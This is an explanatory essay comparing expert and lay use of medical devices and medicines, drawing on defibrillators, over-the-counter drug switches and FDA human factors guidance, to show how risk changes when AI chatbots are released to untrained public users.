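# How risk changes when capable AI moves from expert operators to untrained public users

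## What does an expert user do that an untrained one does not?

A product's risk depends on who uses it and where, as well as on the product itself. A tool can be acceptably safe in a hospital but dangerous at home, because hospital staff do a lot of work to keep it safe that nobody does at home. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue, because a developer can offer the same model to doctors or engineers for their jobs, or to anyone with a phone. Medical device regulators have dealt with products moving from expert to public use for decades. The defibrillator is a useful first case because it has one version for experts and another for the public.

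A defibrillator passes an electric current through the heart to end certain dangerous rhythms, chiefly ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering in which the heart pumps no blood. The shock does nothing for a heart with no electrical activity, and it can cause ventricular fibrillation in a person with a normal pulse. With a manual defibrillator, the operator must therefore read the electrocardiogram (the trace of the heart's electrical activity), decide whether a shock would help, set the energy and choose when to deliver it. Manufacturers design these machines for staff trained in advanced life support, according to *External Manual Defibrillators* (2009), a review by ECRI, which evaluates medical equipment.

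In an automated external defibrillator (AED), software takes over the decision whether to shock. The bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the machine reads the heart rhythm through them. *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, explains that if the rhythm needs a shock, a semi-automated model prompts the user to press a button, while a fully automated one delivers the shock itself. The maker sets the shock's energy in advance. The United States Code's *Liability regarding emergency use of automated external defibrillators* (2000) requires, in its definition of an AED, that the device be able to determine "without intervention by the user" whether to shock. The House Committee on Commerce's report on the bill, *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000* (2000), argues that lay people can use an AED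 safely because the design blocks any shock until the machine has analysed the rhythm and found that one is required. If a bystander panics and presses the button too early, the device does not deliver a shock.

The user still has to notice that somebody has collapsed, fetch the machine, place the pads, press on the chest and stand clear, which most adults can manage. Recorded voice instructions help with several of these steps. The public version can do less than a manual machine. An AED cannot pace a heart or monitor a patient, as ECRI's *Evaluation Background* points out, and rescuers often have to stop chest compressions while it analyses the heart rhythm, so a trained team may do better with a manual machine if one is available. Most manual models can also have an automated mode, which lets more staff use them, and the statute treats such a machine as an AED only in that mode.

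### Users, uses and errors

A *lay user* is a person who uses a product without professional training in the task it serves. The Medical Device Regulation (EU, 2017) similarly defines a lay person as someone without "formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medical discipline". The same person can be an expert user of a general-purpose AI system for one task and a lay user for the next. A surgeon, for example, is a lay user when she asks a chatbot about her lease.

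*Intended use* is the purpose, users and setting for which the maker says a product is meant. The EU definition counts the maker's advertising as well as the label and instructions, so a company that labels a product "for clinicians" but advertises it to patients has arguably widened the intended use. The setting, or *use environment*, matters because it changes what people can do. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency's main guidance on how people use equipment, lists dim light that makes a display hard to see, noise that drowns out an alarm, clutter, distraction and the motion of a moving vehicle. FDA's *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use* (2014) attributes additional problems in homes to the combination of user, environment and device.

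A *use error* is an action or omission by the user that differs from what the manufacturer expected, is not due to device failure alone, and did or could cause harm. FDA adds that the result must also differ from what the user expected. For example, a man with diabetes makes a use error if he puts too little blood on a test strip, gets a wrong reading and takes the wrong dose of insulin. The term does not imply that he is to blame. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the usability standard for medical devices, counts use errors as part of normal use (IEC, 2020), so they are among the risks the manufacturer has to assess and reduce.

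*Abnormal use* is deliberate reckless or violative use that interface design cannot reasonably prevent. Sabotage is an example, and so is deliberate disregard of a safety warning. Under the IEC standard a manufacturer may identify such uses, but the usability process does not assess or mitigate their risks. There is some ground between the two terms. FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as far as possible, and includes under it use by people for whom the maker did not intend the device but who will foreseeably get hold of it. Anyone who builds a tool for professionals and puts it where the public can reach it has users of exactly this kind. (FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026 with updated definitions; the central framework is unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective.)

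A *professional-only release* makes a system available only to trained or verified users for use in their work. A *general-public release* makes it available to anyone, without assuming training or supervision. The category depends on who can use the system, so a website labelled "for clinicians" that is open to every visitor is a general-public release.

FDA staff treat a change of users as a reason to look at a device again, even if its maker has altered nothing inside it. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) first ask whether the manufacturer has changed the interface, the intended users, the uses, the environment, the training or the labelling. If so, they ask whether the change creates or affects a *critical task*, one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. In their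 contrasting example, the maker of software that detects lesions in the gut changes the detection algorithm but keeps the same screen and users, so the human factors part of the application needs only a short summary.

### Four jobs around the tool

The 2016 guidance breaks the use of a blood glucose meter into seven steps. The user puts a strip in the meter, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do next. The meter does the measuring while the user waits, and the user does the other six steps, the last two of which call for some medical knowledge. The list also leaves out an earlier decision, because somebody has to decide that this is the right test for this person before the first step.

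Choosing suitable cases is the first of four jobs that an expert does around a tool. A nurse knows that a finger-prick reading can mislead when a patient's circulation is failing, and sends blood to the laboratory instead. A doctor may ask a chatbot for the usual dose of an unfamiliar drug, but would not ask it whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home. The patient doesn't know where the tool is weak, and may well ask it about the chest pain. Such mistakes are hard to spot afterwards because the tool worked as designed, but on the wrong case.

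An expert user also supplies complete input. A doctor asking a chatbot about a patient's headache might type that it began suddenly, that the neck is stiff and that the patient takes blood thinners. The patient might type "bad headache since last night, what can I take". Both accounts are true, but the patient, not knowing which facts matter, leaves out the ones that would have changed the answer. The chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which helps if it asks the right ones and the patient answers them accurately. The AED avoids this problem because it gets its most important input, the heart rhythm, through the pads.

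An expert can check the output against something known independently of the tool, such as the normal range of a dose, the findings of an examination, or how ill the patient looks. A lay user often has little to go on except the answer itself and how clear and confident it sounds. Experts are still far from perfect at checking, and they too are prone to *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

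Someone then has to act on the output, and recover if it was wrong. A doctor who misses a bad dose when checking the output may still see the patient's blood pressure fall, stop the drug and treat the effects. At home there may be nobody who can do this. The user is often the patient, and FDA includes the condition under treatment, along with mental and emotional state, among the characteristics that affect whether someone can operate a device. Low blood sugar, for instance, clouds the judgement of the person who has to read the meter. Correct advice can also fail at this point if the user doesn't follow it, as when a man reads that he should go to hospital now but decides to see how he feels in the morning.

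The AED could relieve its user of much of this because its designers reduced the task to one yes-or-no question about a signal the machine measures itself. With a general chatbot, the user has to pick the subject, describe the situation in words and interpret a page of prose. The developer can still take over parts of the expert's work by building in follow-up questions or prominent advice to call an ambulance. But the developer can't add an equivalent of the AED's blocked shock button, because an open conversation has no single dangerous act to block.

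### Accountability

The fifth difference is that professionals are accountable to others outside the consultation. A board can suspend their licence, an employer can review the case, and there is usually an insurer who pays for mistakes and sets conditions. This gives professionals a reason to check the AI's advice and makes it more likely that someone keeps a record when the check fails. A lay user who follows bad advice from a chatbot mostly bears the consequences alone.

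US federal law on automated external defibrillators explicitly distinguishes between bystanders and health professionals. A bystander who uses a defibrillator in an apparent cardiac emergency is immune from civil liability for any resulting harm, unless their conduct amounts to gross negligence or worse. A licensed health professional who uses one within the scope of their licence and job does not get this immunity. Whoever acquired the device is also immune, unless the harm came from a failure to tell the emergency services about it, to maintain and test it, or to train the employees likely to use it.

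Congress had a practical reason to shield untrained users of automated external defibrillators from liability. Witnesses told the House Committee on Commerce that fear of lawsuits was keeping the devices out of buildings, although one conceded that the court record did not really justify the fear. Such protection is easy to defend when the machine prevents the worst mistake, but harder to defend when a product leaves the checking to the user.

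### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the jobs combine. An AI system handles a million consultations and gives seriously wrong advice in 1% of them. If *N* is the number of consultations, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of errors that users catch, then users miss *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors.

| Users | Seriously wrong answers | Share caught | Errors that get through |
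|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Lay users, input as good as the experts' | 10,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
| Lay users, poorer input that doubles the error rate | 20,000 | 20% | 16,000 |

The model is the same in the first and last rows. Weaker checking multiplies the uncaught errors by eight, and poorer input doubles that number. To bring lay users back to 1,000 uncaught errors, the developer would have to cut the underlying error rate sixteenfold, from 1% to about 0.06%, or get lay users to catch 95% of the errors, which is more than the experts catch.

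The calculation is crude because it treats every error as equally easy to catch and every caught error as harmless. It also leaves out the harm that results when users misread or disregard good advice. If that happened in just 2% of the 980,000 consultations in the last row that contain no serious error, it would add 19,600 failures, more than all the uncaught errors together.

The table's largest omission makes lay use look worse than it should, because the table compares lay users with experts when many had no expert to ask. For a person who collapses in a railway station, the alternative to a bystander with an AED is usually several minutes without any shock. The House Committee on Commerce reported that the chance of survival falls by 10% with every minute of delay. The training coordinator of the Clark County Fire Department told the committee that survival in Las Vegas casinos rose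 from under 10% to 57% after the casinos installed AEDs and people there received training. These figures date from 2000 and were offered in support of a bill, and casinos with trained people on hand are a favourable setting, but even a much smaller gain would justify a fair number of clumsy rescues.

The same correction applies to the invented example. Suppose 300,000 of the million lay users had nobody to ask, and sound advice sent 5% of them to a doctor with a serious problem they would otherwise have ignored. The release would then have helped 15,000 people, against 16,000 uncaught errors. If a missed illness and a bad piece of advice count as equally grave, the release would look worthwhile at 10% (30,000 people helped) but not at 2% (6,000). Some of the 16,000 would have made the same mistake on their own, so the release did not cause all of that harm. However, some of the remaining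 700,000 could have seen a doctor but asked the chatbot instead, and they may have been worse off as a result. A developer cannot measure these shares by testing the model alone, because they depend on who uses it and what those people would have done without it.

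## When may a product be sold to people without training, and what must its label do?

Under US law, whether the public may buy a medical device depends largely on its instructions. Every device must carry "adequate directions for use" unless a rule exempts it. The federal regulation *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* (eCFR) defines these as directions "under which the layman can use a device safely" and for its intended purposes. If nobody can write such directions, the device can reach the public only through a professional.

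The directions can be inadequate because they omit a use that the company advertises, or one for which people commonly use the device. A chatbot is not necessarily a medical device (a later section covers its legal status), but if it were, the rule about common uses would matter a great deal, because people commonly ask general chatbots about symptoms and medicines, even if the developer didn't intend it.

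The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024) covers devices that are unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of their potential for harm, the method of use or the "collateral measures" that safe use requires. Adequate directions for these devices "cannot be prepared", so the manufacturer does not have to supply any, but it may sell the devices only to practitioners or on their order.

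FDA applies the same three criteria to medicines. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lists some collateral measures that lay people lack the training to carry out, including taking a proper medical history, examining the patient, ordering the right tests, making a diagnosis and following up on treatment. Experts do much the same jobs when they use an AI tool, and the legal test is essentially whether a printed label can replace them.

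Until 1951 the US statute had no criteria for deciding which drugs could be sold without a prescription. Manufacturers decided for themselves, and because different companies reached different answers, pharmacists and customers could not tell whether a drug was safe to use without a doctor. Congress then set the criteria, and FDA now applies them. For most uses, each AI developer still decides for itself whether to release a model to the public, to professionals or to both, as drug makers did with their products before 1951.

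The criteria also limit when a company can sell the same drug both with and without a prescription. FDA allows this only if the two versions differ meaningfully, such as in strength, patient population or the condition they treat. Loperamide, for example, is sold without a prescription for acute diarrhoea and with one for chronic diarrhoea. In a dispute over the laxative MiraLAX, FDA decided that wording the label differently for doctors and consumers is not enough, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2018. By analogy, a developer that offers one model to hospitals and the public under different terms would still have only one product. A separate public version would need a narrower use, less capability or some condition of access.

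### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves prescription requirements to national law and lets the manufacturer name the intended users. If these include lay people, Annex I, the regulation's list of safety and performance requirements, imposes extra duties. The manufacturer must design for lay people's skills and means, and for reasonably foreseeable variation in their technique and surroundings. It must reduce the risk that they will mishandle the device or misread its results. Where appropriate, it must also give them a way to check that the device is working, and a warning if it has failed to produce a valid result.

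Under Annex I, manufacturers must first make the design as safe as they can, then add protective measures such as alarms, and use warnings and training only for the risks that remain. A company therefore may not rely on a paragraph in the manual to address a dangerous screen layout if it could have changed the layout.

The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers tests on samples such as blood and urine, requires the leaflet in a self-test to advise the user what to do after a positive, negative or unclear result, and to explain that false results are possible. The leaflet must also tell the user not to make any medically relevant decision without first consulting a professional. This keeps a professional involved, but does little for a user who has nobody to consult. People who monitor an illness they already know about may adjust their treatment only if they have had suitable training.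 The manufacturer must also submit results from studies with lay users.

### Three studies before a switch

A company can test whether lay people can follow a label instruction such as "Do not use if you take a blood thinner". Manufacturers that want to move a medicine from prescription to open sale, known as a *switch*, use three main kinds of consumer study.

In a *label comprehension study*, researchers show people the label and ask about an invented person, such as whether Anna, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, may use the product. The study measures only understanding. Before it starts, the company sets a target percentage of correct answers for each important message, with higher targets where a misunderstanding would do more harm. To allow for chance, researchers usually require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the target. If the target is 90% and 276 of 300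 participants (92%) answer correctly, the message fails because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 89%. If 282 (94%) answer correctly, the lower end is about 91% and the message passes.

*Self-selection* is a lay user's decision about whether a product is suitable for them. In a *self-selection study*, researchers ask participants whether the product is right for them and compare each answer with a clinician's judgment based on that person's medical history. Somebody who takes warfarin and says "yes, this is right for me" has failed, even if she answered the question about Anna correctly. She may not know that her own tablets are a blood thinner. A person who would benefit from the product but decides against it has also made a mistake, though usually a less dangerous one.

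In an *actual-use study*, people obtain the product and use it in ordinary life, without professional guidance. Researchers count what goes wrong over weeks or months. Participants may double the dose, keep taking the medicine after a warning sign, or continue when a new prescription has made it unsuitable. Some who make these mistakes will have understood the label and chosen correctly on the first day.

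Recruitment matters as much as the questions. FDA wants self-selection studies to exclude almost no one except people who cannot read and understand English. It also wants people with limited literacy to make up about the same share of participants as they do of US adults. Companies revise the label between rounds of testing, so the first version tested is seldom the one sold. Developers who tested chatbots this way would have to recruit people who type badly, don't know the names of their medicines and are not much interested in AI.

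### Lovastatin and naloxone

Between 2000 and 2007, Merck asked FDA three times to allow sales of a daily 20 mg tablet of its cholesterol drug lovastatin (Mevacor) without a prescription. According to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, the 2007 proposal was for men 45 or older and women 55 or older with moderately high LDL cholesterol (130 to 170 mg/dL) and one more risk factor for heart disease. To choose correctly, customers would have had to know their LDL level and risk factors, and recognise when their risk was too high for this dose.

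At the second attempt, in 2005, FDA's outside advisers voted 20–3 against selling lovastatin over the counter. The Hospitalist reported that they worried about people who needed a higher dose and about women taking the drug without knowing they were pregnant. Merck's actual-use study had in effect measured lay users with some expert help, because many of the people who chose correctly had relied on a doctor's advice. MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports that most of the panel did not expect ordinary customers to consult a doctor that much.

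Merck redesigned the label, added a decision tree, and tested the new material on more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop with a pharmacist available to answer questions. Of the 662 people whose label used LDL cholesterol, 473 (71.5%) correctly decided whether the drug was for them. Of those 473, 439 decided that it was not and 34 decided that it was.

The overall score of 71.5% reveals little about the people who matter most, those who would have bought the drug. The other 189 participants decided wrongly, but the published figures do not separate those who wrongly said yes from those who wrongly said no. The share of would-be users who were suitable could be anywhere from 15% (34 of 223), if all 189 wrongly said yes, to 100%, if all 189 wrongly said no. The range is this wide because most of the score comes from people who correctly said no. Pharmacy Times' *OTC Mevacor Gets Thumbs Down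 Again* (2008) gives a more useful figure from the study, reporting that 25% of those who wanted the drug had too little risk of heart disease to qualify.

The advisers voted 11–2 that the study had not shown that consumers could correctly judge whether the drug was right for them, and 10–2 against approval. They generally agreed that the drug was safe and effective. They worried that people at low risk would take a drug they did not need, while people at high risk would treat themselves with a modest dose when they should have been under a doctor's care. FDA refused the application in January 2008.

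Thomas Pickering, a cardiologist and one of the two who voted for approval, argued that statins were extremely safe and that a great many people who needed one were not getting it. He was comparing over-the-counter sale with no treatment, while most of his colleagues were comparing it with treatment by a doctor. Merck's study could not show which comparison was right, because it recorded what people chose in a simulated shop and not what they would otherwise have done.

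Several of the advisers in 2005 preferred sale from behind the pharmacy counter, so that a pharmacist could screen buyers. British pharmacies had started selling a low-dose statin that way in 2004, but US law has no such class of medicines.

Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, requires much less of the buyer, who is usually not the patient and does not need to know anyone's cholesterol level. Failing to give it during an overdose can be fatal, while giving it by mistake does little harm because it has almost no effect on a person who has taken no opioids. It can cause unpleasant withdrawal in someone who depends on them.

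Manufacturers were slow to apply for open sale, so FDA wrote the label itself. In January 2019 it published a model version of the Drug Facts label, the standard panel on US non-prescription medicines, with simple steps and pictures: check the person, give a dose, call the emergency services, watch and repeat the dose if needed, and stay until help arrives. Researchers had tested the wording on about 700 people, including people who used opioids, their friends and relatives, and adolescents. A company then only had to add and test the directions for its own spray or injector. In February 2023 FDA's advisers voted 19–0 in favour of Narcan, a 4 mg nasal spray, and FDA approved it for open sale in March. It approved a second spray, RiVive, in July. For both, FDA concluded that the label was enough for consumers to choose and use the product correctly.

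Both drugs were safe and effective when used appropriately. They differed in how much buyers had to know about themselves and in how much harm a wrong choice would do. A general chatbot gets both kinds of question. Someone may ask it how to help a friend who has stopped breathing, and an hour later whether to start taking a statin. A single label for the whole product would suit the first question much better than the second.

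### Letting software do the screening

Before FDA's 2024 rule, a medicine whose label failed these tests had to stay on prescription. Under the rule, which took effect in May 2025, a company can add a condition that the buyer must meet before getting the drug. In FDA's invented example, a buyer of "Drug X" fills in a questionnaire on the company's secure website. Software uses the answers to calculate the risk of a serious side effect, so the buyer no longer has to weigh them. If the risk is acceptable, the buyer can purchase the drug.

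One critic argued that such a condition was another form of labelling. FDA disagreed, because a label only offers information, whereas a consumer must meet the condition before buying the product. The agency conceded elsewhere in the rule that it "cannot require a consumer to read labeling".

The company must provide evidence that a label alone would be insufficient and that the condition works. Drug makers objected that this forced them to try a label alone and fail first. FDA replied that the evidence need not come from a failed study, but that it would not approve unnecessary conditions, since every condition prevents some people from getting the drug. For the same reason, it allows the prescription version to stay on the market for patients who cannot use the technology or would rather see a doctor.

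FDA expects companies to guard against people lying on a questionnaire, for example by identifying each user or requiring users to affirm that their answers are true. A caregiver may answer for someone else. If the website breaks down, the company must not let buyers skip the condition.

Companies must also report failures of the condition within 15 days of obtaining the basic facts, even if nobody has come to harm. If the software for Drug X miscalculates a risk score and wrongly turns a buyer away, the company must report it, because the same fault could let the wrong person through next time. FDA refused to let companies combine repeated failures into one report, and each report must explain what the company is doing to prevent a recurrence.

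The best evidence that software can screen buyers comes from another statin, rosuvastatin. In a trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), 1,196 people used a web application to check whether they qualified for the drug, and its result matched a clinician's in more than 90% of cases. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the trial, reports that 98% of those who went on to six months of treatment used the drug correctly, and that their LDL cholesterol fell by 35%.

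The large apparent improvement over the 71.5% for lovastatin does not measure what the software added, because the two studies used different drugs, criteria and participants. Only 4.1% of the people in the rosuvastatin trial had limited literacy, far below the share of US adults with low literacy in national surveys. The result is encouraging for people who can find their blood pressure and cholesterol readings and type them in correctly, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

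FDA had approved no product under the rule by July 2026. The agency estimates that developing a medicine with such a condition costs $47.3 million, compared with $31.1 million without one, and companies complained that they would also have to compete with cheap prescription versions. A consultant quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, expected AstraZeneca to apply first, for Crestor, its brand of rosuvastatin. Nobody yet knows how well these conditions work in ordinary sales, where a determined customer can change an answer and try again.

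An AI developer could borrow the idea by requiring a few structured answers before a chatbot gives advice on, say, the dose of a medicine. But a buyer cannot get Drug X tablets without passing, while a chatbot user who dislikes the questions can rephrase the request, present it as fiction or switch to a rival product.

### What plays the part of a label for AI?

AI developers publish three things that resemble parts of a label. The first is the *system card*, a document about a model's abilities, tests and known risks, usually released with the model. It is closest to the information that comes with a prescription drug, which is long, technical and meant for professionals. A researcher or a hospital's purchasing committee can use it, but someone asking the model about a rash is unlikely to open it, and would find little there to help them decide whether to trust the answer.

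A *usage policy* sets out what users may not do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibited using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Such a rule gives the company grounds to act against a business that sells automated diagnoses. It is much less useful as directions for the public, because the chatbot will still discuss a user's symptoms and few people read the policy before asking. FDA would be unlikely to approve a medicine label that prohibited the medicine's most common use.

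The *disclaimer*, a sentence in the answer saying that the system is not a doctor, at least reaches users when they need it, but it had nearly vanished by 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so today's rates may differ.

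The decline matters only if disclaimers change what people do, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on 400 people doing logic and estimation tasks. The interventions reduced over-reliance on the AI but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on it.

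These results are consistent with each other if a warning helps mainly when it gives information about the particular answer. A notice that appears under every reply cannot help users separate good replies from bad ones. If 1% of answers are seriously wrong, the notice is a false alarm the other 99% of the time, and users soon learn to ignore it. Both experiments also took place online with little at stake, so they are a poor guide to how a frightened person behaves.

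The 2025 analysis recommends making disclaimers compulsory and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. That would avoid some of the false alarms, but users could still ignore the warnings, just as some of Merck's participants chose wrongly with a decision tree in front of them and a pharmacist nearby. Adapting disclaimers to severity would also require the system to recognise a dangerous case, and a system that can do that can also withhold a dose until the user supplies the missing fact.

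## How are use errors found and reduced before release?

Before developers can design software to withhold a dose or ask another question, they need to know where users make mistakes and which mistakes are dangerous. Makers of medical devices identify these with a *use-related risk analysis*, a table that lists user tasks, the possible errors in each, the harm that could follow and the control applied. In the format that Fiala and Maiorana present, each row also records how severe the harm would be, whether the task is critical, and how the manufacturer will check that the control works.

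The earlier case of too little blood on a glucose meter's test strip would fill one row. Applying the blood is a critical task because a mistake can lead to a wrong dose of insulin, which can kill. As a control, the meter could show no number until the strip is full, and the manufacturer would check that this works by watching people use the meter.

### Listing what can go wrong

The analysis of use errors starts with users and settings, because a step that is easy for one person can be hard for another. Besides eyesight and dexterity, FDA's 2016 guidance lists literacy, memory, knowledge of similar devices and willingness to learn a new one. The international usability standard also begins with user profiles, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*. While a hospital can describe its nurses fairly precisely, a company that releases a chatbot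 to the public has to plan for users as different as a retired pharmacist and a frightened fifteen-year-old writing in a second language.

Next, the team breaks the use of the product into tasks. For each task, it asks what errors people could make, in what circumstances, and what harm could follow. FDA suggests looking separately at perception, understanding and action. For example, a man with diabetes who checks his blood sugar may find the display too dim to read. He may see "LO" and take it for good news, when it means that his blood sugar is dangerously low. Or he may understand the result, but his hands may shake too much to open his glucose tablets. Separating these failures helps the team choose the right remedy for each, since a brighter screen would not help a man who misunderstands "LO".

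Teams can look for use errors with *failure mode effects analysis*, starting with each user action and asking how it could go wrong. They can also use *fault tree analysis*, starting with a hazard, such as an overdose, and working back to the user actions that could lead to it. FDA recommends a mixed team, which might include a patient who uses the device. It also tells manufacturers to look at complaints, incident databases, and the experience of sales and training staff with similar products.

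*Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* describes such an analysis for a hospital pain monitor in France. The researchers searched incident reports and complaints, read studies of earlier versions and interviewed people who used similar devices. They found eight possible use errors. One would cause no injury or discomfort, four would cause light discomfort, and three could cause serious injury or death. They wrote test scenarios to cover all eight. Every user in the study was an intensive care doctor or nurse, so a version for patients at home would need a new list of possible use errors.

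Even a careful analysis on paper will miss some use errors, because it involves no actual users and, as FDA warns, use errors are often "surprising" to analysts. Manufacturers therefore also watch people use mock-ups and prototypes during development, often asking them to think aloud. FDA calls this *formative evaluation*. When someone makes an error that nobody predicted, the team adds it to the table. Employees may take part, but the results can mislead, because employees may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. An AI developer that tests a chatbot on its own engineers has the same problem.

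### Why severity comes first

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as does the international standard on risk management for medical devices. For use errors, however, FDA relies on severity to decide which ones a manufacturer must design out or reduce. The agency reasons that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many such errors are discovered only when people try the device.

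A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps for a month and count how many motors fail, but it cannot measure how often tired parents will misread the screen at night in the same way, because that rate depends on who buys the product and how they live. It has to guess, and a wrong guess can do a lot of damage when many people use the product. Suppose a team drops a misunderstanding from its list because it guesses that only one conversation in 100,000 will include it. A chatbot that handles ten million health conversations a month would produce 100 cases a month at that rate, or 1,000 if the true rate were ten times higher.

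Whether a task is critical depends on what counts as serious harm. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft the agency has since replaced, defines serious harm as death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The 2016 guidance includes compromised medical care in its definition of harm. This matters for chatbots because a bad answer often harms people by keeping them away from a doctor.

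The 2022 draft includes a hypothetical example of a product with no critical tasks, a fingertip oximeter for clinics and homes. The user puts the device on a finger and reads the level of oxygen in the blood. The manufacturer concludes that mistakes in these two steps could not cause serious harm, partly because the device is only for spot checks and does not interpret the reading. This judgement is generous for home use, where a breathless person might decide not to call for help because of one reassuring reading. If the oximeter also displayed advice on whether to go to hospital, reading the output correctly would clearly be critical.

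Ranking by severity has drawbacks too. A team can't use it to decide which of twenty critical tasks to fix first, and may overlook an error that slightly harms millions of people. Severity rankings also can't show whether a product as a whole does more good than harm, because that depends on rates, as in the earlier calculation of uncaught errors. FDA's draft still includes probability in its definition of use-related risk, and states that eliminating every such risk may be neither necessary nor practical. Somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after all the controls.

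### Design first, instructions last

FDA's order of preference for controls comes from the same risk management standard and matches the order in the EU's Annex I: safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A manufacturer can make the design safer by shaping a connector so that it fits only the right socket, removing a feature that people select by mistake, or automating a step that they often get wrong. Protective measures include a guard, a low-battery alarm, or a screen that requires certain data before the user can continue.

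The order reflects how much each control depends on the user. A connector that doesn't fit the wrong port prevents the error even if the user is distracted or has never seen the manual. A warning works only if the user has it to hand, reads it and remembers it, and people gradually forget what they learn in training. *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics* describes design controls as moving the burden from the user's "carefulness" to the device's "robustness".

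Manufacturers usually need several controls for one hazard. Unless a design change makes the error impossible, FDA also expects them to revise the labelling and any training. They must then test the result, because a control can create a new hazard. For example, a chatbot that asks ten questions before it answers may get better information from most people, but someone in pain may give up before finishing them.

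Moving from expert to public users most weakens the controls that depend on training. A hospital can require its staff to take a course every year and bar untrained people from using the machine. The developer of a public chatbot can do neither. If the professional version relies on training to prevent a serious error, the public version needs a design change or a protective measure instead.

### What FDA changed in 2026

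FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), a final guidance published on 29 May, covers how much of its human factors work a manufacturer should submit when it applies to market a device. The guidance is not binding, but FDA expects applications to follow it from 1 August.

FDA's first attempt, a draft from 2016, was a list of high-priority device types. Manufacturers objected that a risky device could escape simply because it was not on the list, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA Human Factors Final Guidance 2026*, a consultant's guide for applicants. The final guidance replaces the list with four decision points, which would suit a new kind of product better:

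- **A.** Is this a modification of an existing device? If so, the manufacturer goes to B. If the device is new, it goes straight to C.
- **B.** Has the manufacturer changed the interface, the intended users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling? If not, the application falls into Category 1. If so, it goes on to C.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the modification add or affect any? If not, the application falls into Category 2. If so, it goes on to D.
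- **D.** Given the interface's history and complexity and the adequacy of existing controls, should FDA see data from a final test on users? If not, the application falls into Category 2. If so, it falls into Category 3.

A Category 1 application needs only a conclusion and a short summary. For Category 2, the manufacturer also describes the users, settings, interface and known problems, and explains why it is not submitting test data. Category 3 requires a full report with the risk analysis and test results.

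*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft, under which any "yes" at C led to Category 3. FDA's example is a new single-use blood lancet. It has critical tasks, but its interface is simple and much like others that have been on the market for years, so the application falls into Category 2. By contrast, a manufacturer that replaces the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen and new icons needs a new test. According to the 2022 draft, doctors used to the old screen could carry their habits over to the new one and delay treatment.

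Changing the intended users is enough to take a manufacturer past point B. Strochlic (2026) reports in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance* that the new examples include special user groups such as children. Chen describes one in which a company adds children to the users of an automated insulin system without changing the interface. Adding them still raises questions about complexity and the severity of errors.

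New users do not automatically require a new test, because points C and D still follow. At D, however, the relevant history is use by the intended users in the intended setting, so a good ten-year record in hospitals would be weak evidence for a release to homes. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists circumstances that favour testing, including a change of setting compared with similar devices and an increase in the severity of possible harm. A manufacturer that skips the test because its controls still work needs "objective evidence" that they do, according to the guidance quoted in Al-Faruque's (2026) *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*.

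Point D leaves much to judgement. At a public briefing in July, Fiala and Maiorana declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, since the same device may be harder to use at home than in a hospital, and features such as AI keep changing what counts as complex. Lenz expects FDA and manufacturers to disagree sometimes, for instance over whether a complicated interface with a long record of safe use still needs testing.

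The categories determine only what a manufacturer sends to FDA. Fiala and Maiorana said a company should apply the same process in every category and keep the records even if it doesn't submit them. Lenz suggests that inspectors may now look at those records more closely.

On 3 August, FDA revised its 2016 guidance, shortening the section on documentation and deleting the report outline, which now appears in the May document. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers must still identify critical tasks, reduce risk through design as far as possible, and test the product with each distinct group of users, counting lay people and professionals as separate groups.

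The new definition of abnormal use could matter to AI developers. Research Collective reports that it now means a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. A manufacturer therefore still has to deal with a deliberate workaround if a reasonable change to the interface would have prevented it.

### One chatbot, two versions

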